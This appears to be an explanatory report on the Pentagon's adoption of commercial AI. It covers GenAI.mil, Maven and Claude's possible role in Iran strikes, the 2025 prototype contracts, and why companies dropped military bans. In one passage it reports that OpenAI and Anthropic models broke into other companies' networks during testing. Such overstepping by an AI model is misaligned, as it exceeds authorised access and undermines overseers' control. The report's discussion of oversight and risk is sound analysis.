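Meta's partnership with Anduril, announced in May 2025, is mainly about hardware. In a release carried by ASDNews, *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), Anduril said the companies would design, build and field extended reality (XR) products. XR covers headsets that show a virtual scene or add digital information to the wearer's view. It said the products would sharpen soldiers' perception and give them "intuitive control of autonomous platforms on the battlefield". Private investors funded the work, and Anduril said using commercial parts would save the military billions of dollars.

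Bloomberg Government's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) reported that one product would be an AI-powered helmet. Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey also co-founded the headset maker Oculus, which he sold to Meta in 2014.

Anduril and Meta hoped to sell to the Army. In early 2025 Anduril announced that it was taking over a program from Microsoft to give every soldier an augmented-reality helmet. UploadVR reported that Anduril and Meta had already submitted a joint white paper for the next version, called Soldier-Borne Mission Command. According to Army Technology, the partnership also promotes US and allied use of Llama for national security.

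A soldier could use a headset to direct an armed drone, but Anduril did not specify which platforms soldiers would control or whether those platforms would carry weapons.

### GenAI.mil

Office work is by far the largest documented use. GenAI.mil started with a version of Google's Gemini that the Pentagon had cleared for Impact Level 5. Pete Hegseth emailed the workforce to say he expected everyone to start using it immediately.

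Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official Pentagon article, says ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government launched on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had announced its version more than six months earlier in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Some coverage, including The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, described both models as already on the site before August. If the official account is right, Gemini users accounted for nearly all of the site's growth until then.

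The number of unique GenAI.mil users grew fast. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported 1.1 million in February. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) in April that there were more than 1.2 million, and Michael gave a figure of 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, 2026).

On September 22, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. He estimated that about 500,000 of them used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another top official. Either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things, because one week's users can't outnumber everyone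 who has ever used the site.

These figures are the Pentagon's own counts, given by officials, most of them speaking on the record. The starting point is uncertain. Michael said there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025, but Mazol gave the same number for the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier, when staff were using models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built.

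Hegseth told everyone to log in, so the half a million regular users are better evidence that people find the site useful than the total number of users. Pressure from managers may raise the number of regular users too. One official told Vincent that staff could not submit work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

Much of the work is routine. OpenAI's examples include summarizing policy documents, drafting contracting materials and writing compliance checklists. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok for Government offers several reasoning modes and reusable playbooks for recording an office's procedures. The Pentagon presents both as versions for military users, but it has said more about their features than their training, so it's unclear how much the developers changed the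 underlying models.

OpenAI said data from GenAI.mil would stay in the government environment and would not be used to train its public or commercial models. It also said its safeguards would support "all lawful uses", which is close to the wording Anthropic refused to accept in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Harper also reported that, according to a Pentagon official, staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. But an anonymous official with access to the site told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents." The official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account as in four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience, and other offices may have had better access. Still, someone can be counted as a GenAI.mil user while doing most of their work without it.

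The Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its Secret and Top Secret networks and in its most restricted programs, but it may not have enough computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and called for using smaller models where they are good enough. Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

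### The Maven Smart System

Language models seem to have come closest to combat in the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines intelligence and data from separate systems for commanders and speeds up finding and attacking targets. Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the growth to the war in Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

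The Pentagon has made Maven a long-term commitment. In 2025 it raised the contract ceiling to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is normally permanent and has its own place in the budget. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps expanded its Maven licensing on October 1.

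Many of Maven's 100,000 users may never look at a target. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Pentagon is also giving Maven to the National Guard Bureau.

Officials have revealed much less about what the language models do inside Maven. The original Project Maven relied on computer vision, which doesn't require a language model. A language model could summarize what the military knows about a building, suggest and rank targets, or let an officer search intelligence reports by asking ordinary questions.

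Michael said that Maven had moved off Claude, which officially confirms that Claude used to be part of it. He also said that troops liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster" than both ChatGPT and Claude. His remarks are good evidence that troops were using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven. But he offered no measurements, and the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so his comparison is weak evidence about which model works best.

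The Pentagon still depended on outside companies for computing after it changed models. Mazol said that the department can't use commercial data centers to train models on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build data centers that the government would own and contractors would operate. For work that moved there, the Pentagon would own the kind of computing infrastructure that Amazon provided for Claude.

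### Venezuela and Iran

The evidence about Venezuela is the thinnest. In February 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro the month before. The report did not establish what Claude did. The military may have used it to summarize intelligence in the weeks before the raid or to help during the raid itself. Claude was already available on classified networks through Palantir, which makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it.

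The evidence about Iran is stronger, although no single source ties it together. The United States began the war, which it calls Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. Stanley said on the record that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He credited Maven and AI in general but did not mention Claude or any other language model. According to Michael, Claude was in Maven until an unspecified date months before September. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with an AI platform that ran Claude.

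Claude was therefore very probably available to at least some of the people planning strikes when the war began, but it is unclear whether it identified any of the targets. The official statements don't describe its role, and Stan's figure counts the targets that the military struck using the platform as a whole. Computer vision, or analysts who didn't use Claude, may have identified some of them.

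A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace is a reason to ask how carefully people checked the software's output, but it doesn't rule out proper review or show how long anyone spent on a particular strike. Many teams can work at the same time, and militaries often prepare targets for an opening attack well in advance.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful US strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime.

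It is not publicly known whether Claude was involved in the strike. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played, and called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". According to Stan, Amodei also said this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Amodei's uncertainty is believable, because Anthropic probably couldn't see how people used Claude inside Maven. Neither his uncertainty nor Claude's presence in Maven shows whether Claude helped select the school. The military could have attacked the wrong building because of an old map or an analyst's mistake. If someone did ask Claude about the site, it might have repeated an error already in the intelligence.

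Amodei's point about the company's policies is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic has published. Its November 2026 usage policy bars software for targeting unless a government contract makes an exception. Anthropic may have agreed to an exception covering Maven, or may have distinguished between identifying a possible target and controlling a weapon. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the contract.

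To establish whether Claude was involved, investigators would need to know how the school got onto the target list, what Maven displayed about it and what the people who approved the strike saw. The Pentagon would hold most of the relevant records, and Palantir might hold some.

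## What did the Pentagon's 2025 contracts buy?

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build AI prototypes. Each agreement had a headline value of up to $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to each company.

The agreements also provided for extensive discussions between the companies and the Pentagon. Company experts would brief officials on upcoming models, run exercises with them and forecast the risks of their own products. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and plans. Little of this was public until September 2026, when The Intercept described contract documents it had sued to obtain.

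### The June and July awards

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), then the Pentagon's main AI office, made the first award to OpenAI. The agreement began on June 16, 2025, and called for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the running of a large organization. DefenseScoop listed finance, human resources, supply chains, legal analysis and procurement among the uses. A CDAO official told the outlet that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows" (work done by AI agents) "to address our hardest challenges".

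On July 14 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI seems to have won only one contract, although it appears in both announcements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* listed only Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC as new recipients in July. xAI evidently signed through AIQ Phase, since Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported xAI's award on the same day.

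All four deals were Other Transaction agreements, so a successful prototype could lead straight into production. Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, presented the company's award as a continuation of its "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon". Seven years earlier, Google had told its staff it would not renew the Maven contract.

The Pentagon did not specify which missions the prototypes would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). When DefenseScoop asked how the CDAO had checked that the four models were safe to use, an official instead described the purpose of the awards. Safety was an obvious concern because a recent update had caused xAI's Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and, in one case, to call itself "MechaHitler".

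In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these contracts. The Pentagon could still test the prototypes it was ordering before anyone relied on them, but the CDAO was already giving staff access to commercial models by other routes.

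Those routes included an Army website run with the company Ask Sage, a Pentagon data platform called Advana, and the Maven Smart System. So the awards were probably not the main way of paying for everyday chatbot access. ChatGPT and Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until more than a year after the awards (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Ceilings, obligations and payments

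A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement unless it raises the limit. An obligation is money it has legally committed, and a payment is money it has handed over, normally after the company has done some of the work. An agreement with a $200 million ceiling can therefore end after the government has paid $2 million or less.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial site's copy of the contract record, includes the Pentagon's notice of the OpenAI award, which gave a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation of $1,999,998. It lists a total obligation of $1,999,999 by March 31, 2026.

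The recorded commitment had therefore risen by one dollar in nine months, during which the Pentagon extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. The record includes no explanation for the increase. It also lists the agreement's maximum potential value as $1,999,999, so someone who checked only the database fields would not find the $200 million ceiling.

The Pentagon obligated the same $1,999,998 to each of the other three companies, according to HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*). Those records date from August 2025, and the Pentagon may have committed more since. At the time of the awards, the four obligations came to about $8 million, or 1% of the contracts' combined ceilings of $800 million.

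None of these records shows what the Pentagon has paid. In a separate deal in October 2025, Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, agreed to spend $3.5 million on a year of "AI platform training" from OpenAI. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes this as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, but HigherGov lists the sum as an obligation too, so the money may not have been paid yet. Still, Cyber Command had committed 75% more to this training contract than the CDAO had committed to its better-known prototype agreement with OpenAI.

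The Pentagon may be spending more on the models than these figures show. It can also pay for their use through other contracts, including those with cloud companies and Palantir, and database entries can lag behind events. Poulson reported that in late February 2026 the government began redirecting its main public contract database to a site that requires an account, which makes the entries harder to reach.

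Poulson also found two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI that a security researcher had inserted into official databases to expose a weakness. The fakes are a reason for caution about the databases, but they give little reason to doubt the initial obligations for the four prototype agreements, because those match the Pentagon's own announcements.

A high ceiling still benefits both sides because the Pentagon can add work without starting a new agreement. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are individual jobs under a broader contract. The official notices instead describe a separate prototype agreement with each company. Under either arrangement, no company could count on receiving the other $198 million.

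The Pentagon's notices originally estimated that the work would finish in July 2026, but contract records now show an end date in mid-2027. From the start, Anthropic described its deal as a two-year agreement.

### What the companies agreed to deliver

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives the fullest account of the terms. It draws on more than 400 pages covering the original agreements and later amendments. The outlet obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has published them on its website.

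The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and the case is continuing. Its reporting on the contracts is openly hostile to the whole industry's military work. Its quotations are more dependable than its descriptions of what the deals mean, because readers can check the quotations against the published papers.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses covered nearly everything a military does, from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

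All four agreements also provided for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Suppose that analysts want a model to notice when two intelligence reports contradict each other. The process might go like this:

1. The Pentagon gives the company a benchmark, a set of sample reports for which analysts already know the right answers.
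2. The company runs its model on the reports and finds the contradictions it misses.
3. Engineers adjust the model or the software around it, then run the test again.
4. Analysts try the new version on their own work and report what still goes wrong.

This kind of work explains much of the information sharing. An engineer can't improve a model for a military task without learning something about the task. But the companies also agreed to help the Pentagon think about AI more generally. They were to provide:

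- briefings on how well their models perform, on current and likely uses, and on future trends
- feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI
- seminars and training for military staff
- tabletop exercises, in which company engineers and policy experts work through simulated situations with officials
- "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning attempts to predict the dangers of coming models

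Under terms specific to its agreement, Google would lead several seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings. The briefings on adversaries would be close to intelligence briefings. Google can offer them because foreign hackers attack its products, and it may notice a new technique before the government does.

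The Pentagon could give the companies benchmark data, its plans for future AI adoption, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". The briefings were partly meant to inform the "development / release of technologies". That wording is loose, but it seems to mean that the briefings could influence what a company built and when it released it.

Knowing how the Pentagon intends to use AI in two years also helps a company prepare products for the military, which would have given the four recipients an advantage over smaller rivals. The papers show only that the Pentagon could share this information, not how often it did or how much it revealed.

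The CDAO said in its July 2025 announcement that the partnerships would increase the companies' ability "to understand and address critical national security needs".

### What the Pentagon blacked out

The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the contract documents. As the work went on, officials added new purchases, then blacked out the descriptions before releasing the amendments. They cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public therefore has a reasonable picture of what the Pentagon ordered in the summer of 2025 but knows much less about what it was ordering by 2026.

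The Pentagon also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 2026 amendment that put OpenAI's models on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

Some of the documents the Pentagon released may not be final. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that one version of an amendment to OpenAI's contract was a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The outlet had requested only signed contracts, and none of the documents were labeled as drafts. A government lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation. If the Pentagon released one draft by mistake, it could have released others. The information-sharing terms are more likely to be final, because they appear in all four companies'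 agreements and nobody seems to have disputed them.

### Close collaboration and self-reported risks

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military uses of machine learning, thinks the papers show a much closer relationship than outsiders had understood. Goodfriend told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the military to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing".

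The first part of that claim is well supported, because a company that was only selling software would not need to join military simulations or hear about operational missions. The second part goes beyond the passages that The Intercept quotes, which mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems but not targeting. The redacted text could contain evidence for it, but that is a guess.

Some evidence comes from outside the contracts. According to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, including for "target identification". No official has described Claude's role in the war so specifically. But Claude reached the Maven Smart System through Palantir, so the report does not show that Anthropic's prototype agreement paid for that work.

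Goodfriend also doubts the companies' limits on autonomous weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept proclaiming those limits long after signing contracts that mentioned "autonomous systems". That phrase could also cover a cargo drone or a program that repairs computer networks, and a company could build either one and still refuse to build a weapon that chooses its own targets. But The Intercept quotes nothing from the 2025 agreements that distinguishes autonomous weapons from other autonomous systems.

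Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI, is more worried about the risk forecasts. A company has a conflict of interest when it judges the dangers of a product it is trying to sell. Khlaaf said the forecasts published so far contain little evidence and tend to dwell on risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf wants independent experts to assess the models instead, and called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies settle questions of risk "with life-or-death consequences".

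The conflict of interest gives a company a reason to hide defects and also to exaggerate what its next model will do. An official who expects a dramatic advance has a reason to buy early, and forecasts about China's progress can have the same effect. Comparing what the four competitors say should help the Pentagon detect some of the exaggeration, but all four benefit if it decides that it needs more AI.

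The Pentagon argues in the contracts that the companies have "a clear vision of the next wave" of frontier AI, and that their forecasts would help it prepare for the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise". Such a surprise might be a model that finds weaknesses in military networks faster than anyone can repair them. The developer would probably know about the model months before its release, and before independent experts had a chance to test it.

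The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies for forecasts, but less reason to accept them unchecked. It could use the forecasts as early warnings and have its own staff or outside experts test the models. The visible contract terms do not seem to prevent this, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon does it.

Khlaaf supported the criticism by citing recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. The cases raise real doubts about whether OpenAI and Anthropic can control their systems. They are weaker evidence that the two companies hide risks, since the public learned of the break-ins from the companies' own disclosures.

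### A dollar for civilian agencies

That summer, civilian agencies could get the companies' ordinary products for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged the offers through a program called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced on August 6 that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, and GSA (2025) announced on August 12 that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. GSA (2025) added Google's Gemini for Government on August 21. It was priced at $0.47 per agency for a year, according to *New! Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, a leaflet from the reseller Carahsoft.

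These agencies were getting finished software for office work. OpenAI said state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot had saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. The Pentagon was paying for prototypes and for the time and advice of the people who built the models. Even its $2 million for each company was far more than the $1 price of the office software.

The companies can hardly have expected these prices to cover their costs. They presumably hoped that government workers would get used to the products and that agencies would later pay more. Anthropic lost that chance in 2026, when GSA ended its OneGov deal during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Anthropic's legal complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

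OpenAI has since moved to charging for use, so an agency's bill will grow as its staff use the models more. Under a new agreement with GSA, described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), government customers pay no license fee (normally $15 per user per month) and get half off usage. GSA says the discount will last for more than two years.

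## Why did the companies change course?

The companies say that democracies need to stay ahead of China in AI, and that helping the US military is part of this. They may well believe it, but the rivalry with China was already years old when Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, so it can't by itself explain why the companies began dropping their bans in 2024.

The order of events suggests that the companies changed course because they had built general-purpose models that government agencies wanted, and they needed large customers to help pay for them. President Trump's return to office came too late to start the change, but it probably sped it up.

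### The case the companies make

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power". He wrote that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He also complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough (Axios, 2024, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*).

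Altman proposed four steps: better security, many more data centers and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms. None involved selling models to the military. OpenAI (2024) made the connection to military work in October, writing that AI could help democracies protect people, deter adversaries and "even prevent future conflict". Its examples of possible work were mild, such as logistics, translation and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

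Google used the same premise when it removed its four exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote in the announcement that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". In January 2026, Hassabis told staff that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times, which was summarizing a report based on a recording.

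Meta's argument was about whose software the world would use. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, predicted that one open-source standard for AI would spread around the world, as Linux and Android had. He wanted that standard to be American, not Chinese, and presented government use of Llama as a way to help establish it. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) repeated the argument and endorsed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

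Anthropic has the best evidence that its stated motive is sincere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. However, the figure is Amodei's own, and he published it while trying to persuade the Pentagon of Anthropic's loyalty.

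These arguments appeared, or at least became more forceful, after the policies had changed. OpenAI said it made its January 2024 edit for clarity. In mid-2024 Anthropic wrote about elected governments and warnings that could open "a window for diplomacy", but did not mention China. By 2026 Amodei was writing about defeating "our autocratic adversaries". Executives may have held these views privately all along, but they did not give them as reasons at first.

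The argument also doesn't settle which military jobs a company should accept. Amodei uses it to justify refusing mass domestic surveillance, which he thinks would damage the democracy that the military is supposed to defend. Google used it when it deleted its commitments to refuse certain work. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, accepts that a company can work with democracies against China, but argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that it can do so without giving in to every demand Trump makes.

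### What each explanation predicts

Four other explanations compete with the companies' own. The table shows what to expect if each were the main reason.

| Main reason | Who should move first | Which limits should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping democracies ahead of China | Whoever is most worried about China, at any time since the mid-2010s | Limits on uses that would harm democracy at home |
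| Money | The company with the greatest need for new revenue | Limits that cost few sales |
| Favor with the Trump administration | Whoever has most to gain or fear, after November 2024 | None that the administration dislikes |
| Government demand | Whoever has a model that agencies want and can install | Limits that the customer accepts |
| Shaping military use from inside | The developers most concerned about safety | A few firm limits, kept even at a high cost |

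The main events happened in this order:

- **October 30, 2023:** President Joe Biden orders officials to prepare a national-security memorandum on AI.
- **January 10, 2024:** OpenAI deletes its ban on military use.
- **June 2024:** Anthropic begins to allow exceptions for government customers.
- **October 17, 2024:** Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, reports on the company's sales effort.
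- **October 24, 2024:** Biden issues the memorandum, and OpenAI publishes its approach to national security the same day.
- **November 4, 2024:** Meta opens Llama to national-security agencies.
- **November 5, 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election.
- **February 4, 2025:** Google removes its exclusions.
- **June and July 2025:** The Pentagon makes its awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

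OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their rules before the 2024 presidential election. Meta did so only a day before, but it announced 14 partners at once, so it must have been recruiting them for some time.

### Favor with the administration

OpenAI changed its policy ten months before the 2024 election, when Biden was president and running for re-election, so it is hard to believe that the company expected Trump to win and was acting early to please him.

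Google fits this explanation better. It changed its principles about two weeks after its chief executive attended Trump's inauguration, and it never publicly explained why it needed to remove the old exclusions. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) reports that when AFP asked, a spokesperson pointed to the announcement, which did not mention the promises Google had dropped. But Google was also the last of the four companies to loosen its restrictions, and it may simply have wanted to catch up with its rivals.

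The new administration probably made the shift happen faster. Within months of taking office, Trump issued orders to speed up the government's use of AI and simplify defense buying. By late July 2025, four companies had Pentagon agreements. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the models were improving and companies had been pitching them to the military since at least the previous fall.

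The companies were seeking influence in Washington before Trump returned. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI firms that had won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in recipients. Between 2022 and 2024, donations from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60%. The firms' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. These sums are small beside what the prime contractors spend, and they aren't enough to establish whether a company changed its rules to please anyone.

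Meta had a more specific reason to want the government's goodwill. Days before its announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an old version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence. Michael McCaul, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report as a reason for tighter export controls. Controls on open models would have threatened Meta's strategy of releasing Llama openly.

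In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) thought Meta could not have assembled so many partners in a few days just to answer Reuters, but argued that fear of such criticism was part of its motive. Llama is harder to describe as a gift to China if American soldiers rely on it. This motive explains Meta's timing better than a wish for revenue does, since Meta gives Llama away.

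### Demand from the government

Biden's memorandum is the clearest official request for the companies' help. It warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acted quickly and worked with industry, civil society and academia. It noted that much of the necessary computing power and expertise was in private hands.

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) was also meant to make it easier for companies to sell AI to the government. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days, the group was to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules so that companies "without experienced contracting teams" could compete. The memorandum also required agencies to protect civil liberties and keep military AI within a responsible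 human chain of command.

The memorandum came after OpenAI's edit, Anthropic's exceptions and OpenAI's plans with DARPA, so it can't have caused any of them. But CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* traces the memorandum to the executive order of October 2023. From then on, any company that followed Washington closely knew that the government was planning to use more AI for national security.

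The memorandum probably mattered more as a signal than as a change in the rules. The working group's recommendations were not due until May 2025, four months into Trump's term. They concerned the ordinary purchasing regulations, which the Pentagon largely bypassed in its 2025 awards.

On the day of the release, OpenAI wrote that the new framework "opens up the potential" for more national-security work. The company had already spent several months developing a process in which its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed national-security use.

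The government had long wanted Silicon Valley's help. In 2018 it wanted Google's engineers to work on drone footage, but by 2024 an intelligence agency could make good use of the same model that a law firm or an insurer was buying. That made it easier for companies to agree, because they could begin selling to the military without first building a military product.

Demand also predicts the companies' usage limits fairly well. Anthropic's first exceptions covered foreign intelligence analysis, for which agencies had a legal mandate and plenty of documents. But demand can't be the only explanation, because when the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" terms in 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted them and Anthropic did not.

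### Money and investors

By late 2024 the industry had spent enormous sums on generative AI and was under pressure to show a return, which Hays said made the Pentagon appealing. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, said defense contracts were hard to win but could bring in money for years. Executives had also watched Palantir and Anduril collect hundreds of millions of dollars.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Amazon, Anthropic's largest, had a commercial reason to encourage military work. Both sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and each could offer more if its service included the developer's models. Even if a developer's own military contracts were small, it could therefore help its main backer earn money from the military.

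The contracts were small at first, and the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon committed to each company in 2025 can't have justified the change. Money explains the change only if the companies were thinking about much larger contracts later.

Investors became more interested in defense. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by the Bulletin. This is limited evidence that investors led the AI companies to change course. The figures include weapons makers and drone companies, so they are of little help in explaining why investors backed a company like OpenAI. Most of the increase also came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had changed their rules, so investors may have been responding to the same political events as the companies, or to the companies themselves.

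Investors' attitudes seem to have started changing earlier. One venture capitalist told Hays that the change began with an essay on "American Dynamism" that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had published about two years before. The essay argued that defense companies were working in the national interest. "Executives started to think, 'Oh, ok,'" the investor said. By 2024, taking military work was unlikely to drive away a developer's investors, even if they had not asked for it.

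Money is also likely to weaken companies' limits over time. A former Pentagon official told Hays that some technology companies try to stay out of the "kill chain", but that their worries can fade as the sums grow: "Once you get in, you want to expand." OpenAI roughly followed this path, moving from administrative and cybersecurity work to drone defenses within a year. Anthropic also accepted a wider range of work, but in 2026 it gave up a major customer to keep two limits, which a company interested only in sales would not do.

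### Influence from inside

Some developers say they can make military AI safer by supplying it. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that it wanted to help set norms for using AI in national security. It expanded on this argument in its July 2026 principles, saying that democratic governments can only control AI they understand, and that they learn about it by working with the people who build it. OpenAI says this work should also reveal uses for which AI "is not yet ready".

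Anthropic fits the prediction well. It cares a lot about safety by industry standards, and it moved early. According to Amodei, it was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. It also kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons when the Pentagon threatened to punish it.

But the influence was mutual. Anthropic had begun with foreign intelligence analysis, and by February 2026 Amodei was listing operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. He called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. He still described two firm limits, but Anthropic now accepted a much wider range of work.

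There is less evidence that Anthropic changed the military. Amodei says the company offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. To improve how a customer behaves, a supplier needs the customer to listen and ideally needs to see what the customer is doing. Anthropic had no assurance of either on classified networks.

The wish for influence may still have been sincere, and it helps explain why safety-minded people inside these companies went along with military work. It can't explain why Google and Meta changed course, because their stated reasons were mostly about competition.

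### Why the protests did not work this time

Google's staff helped end its part in Project Maven in 2018. In 2026 they tried again, with colleagues at OpenAI, and lost.

Early that year, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter. According to the Bulletin, they asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. That spring, Google and OpenAI signed agreements to put their models on classified networks.

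On April 27, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also argued that Google can't monitor its models on a network cut off from the internet, so the company would have to trust the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

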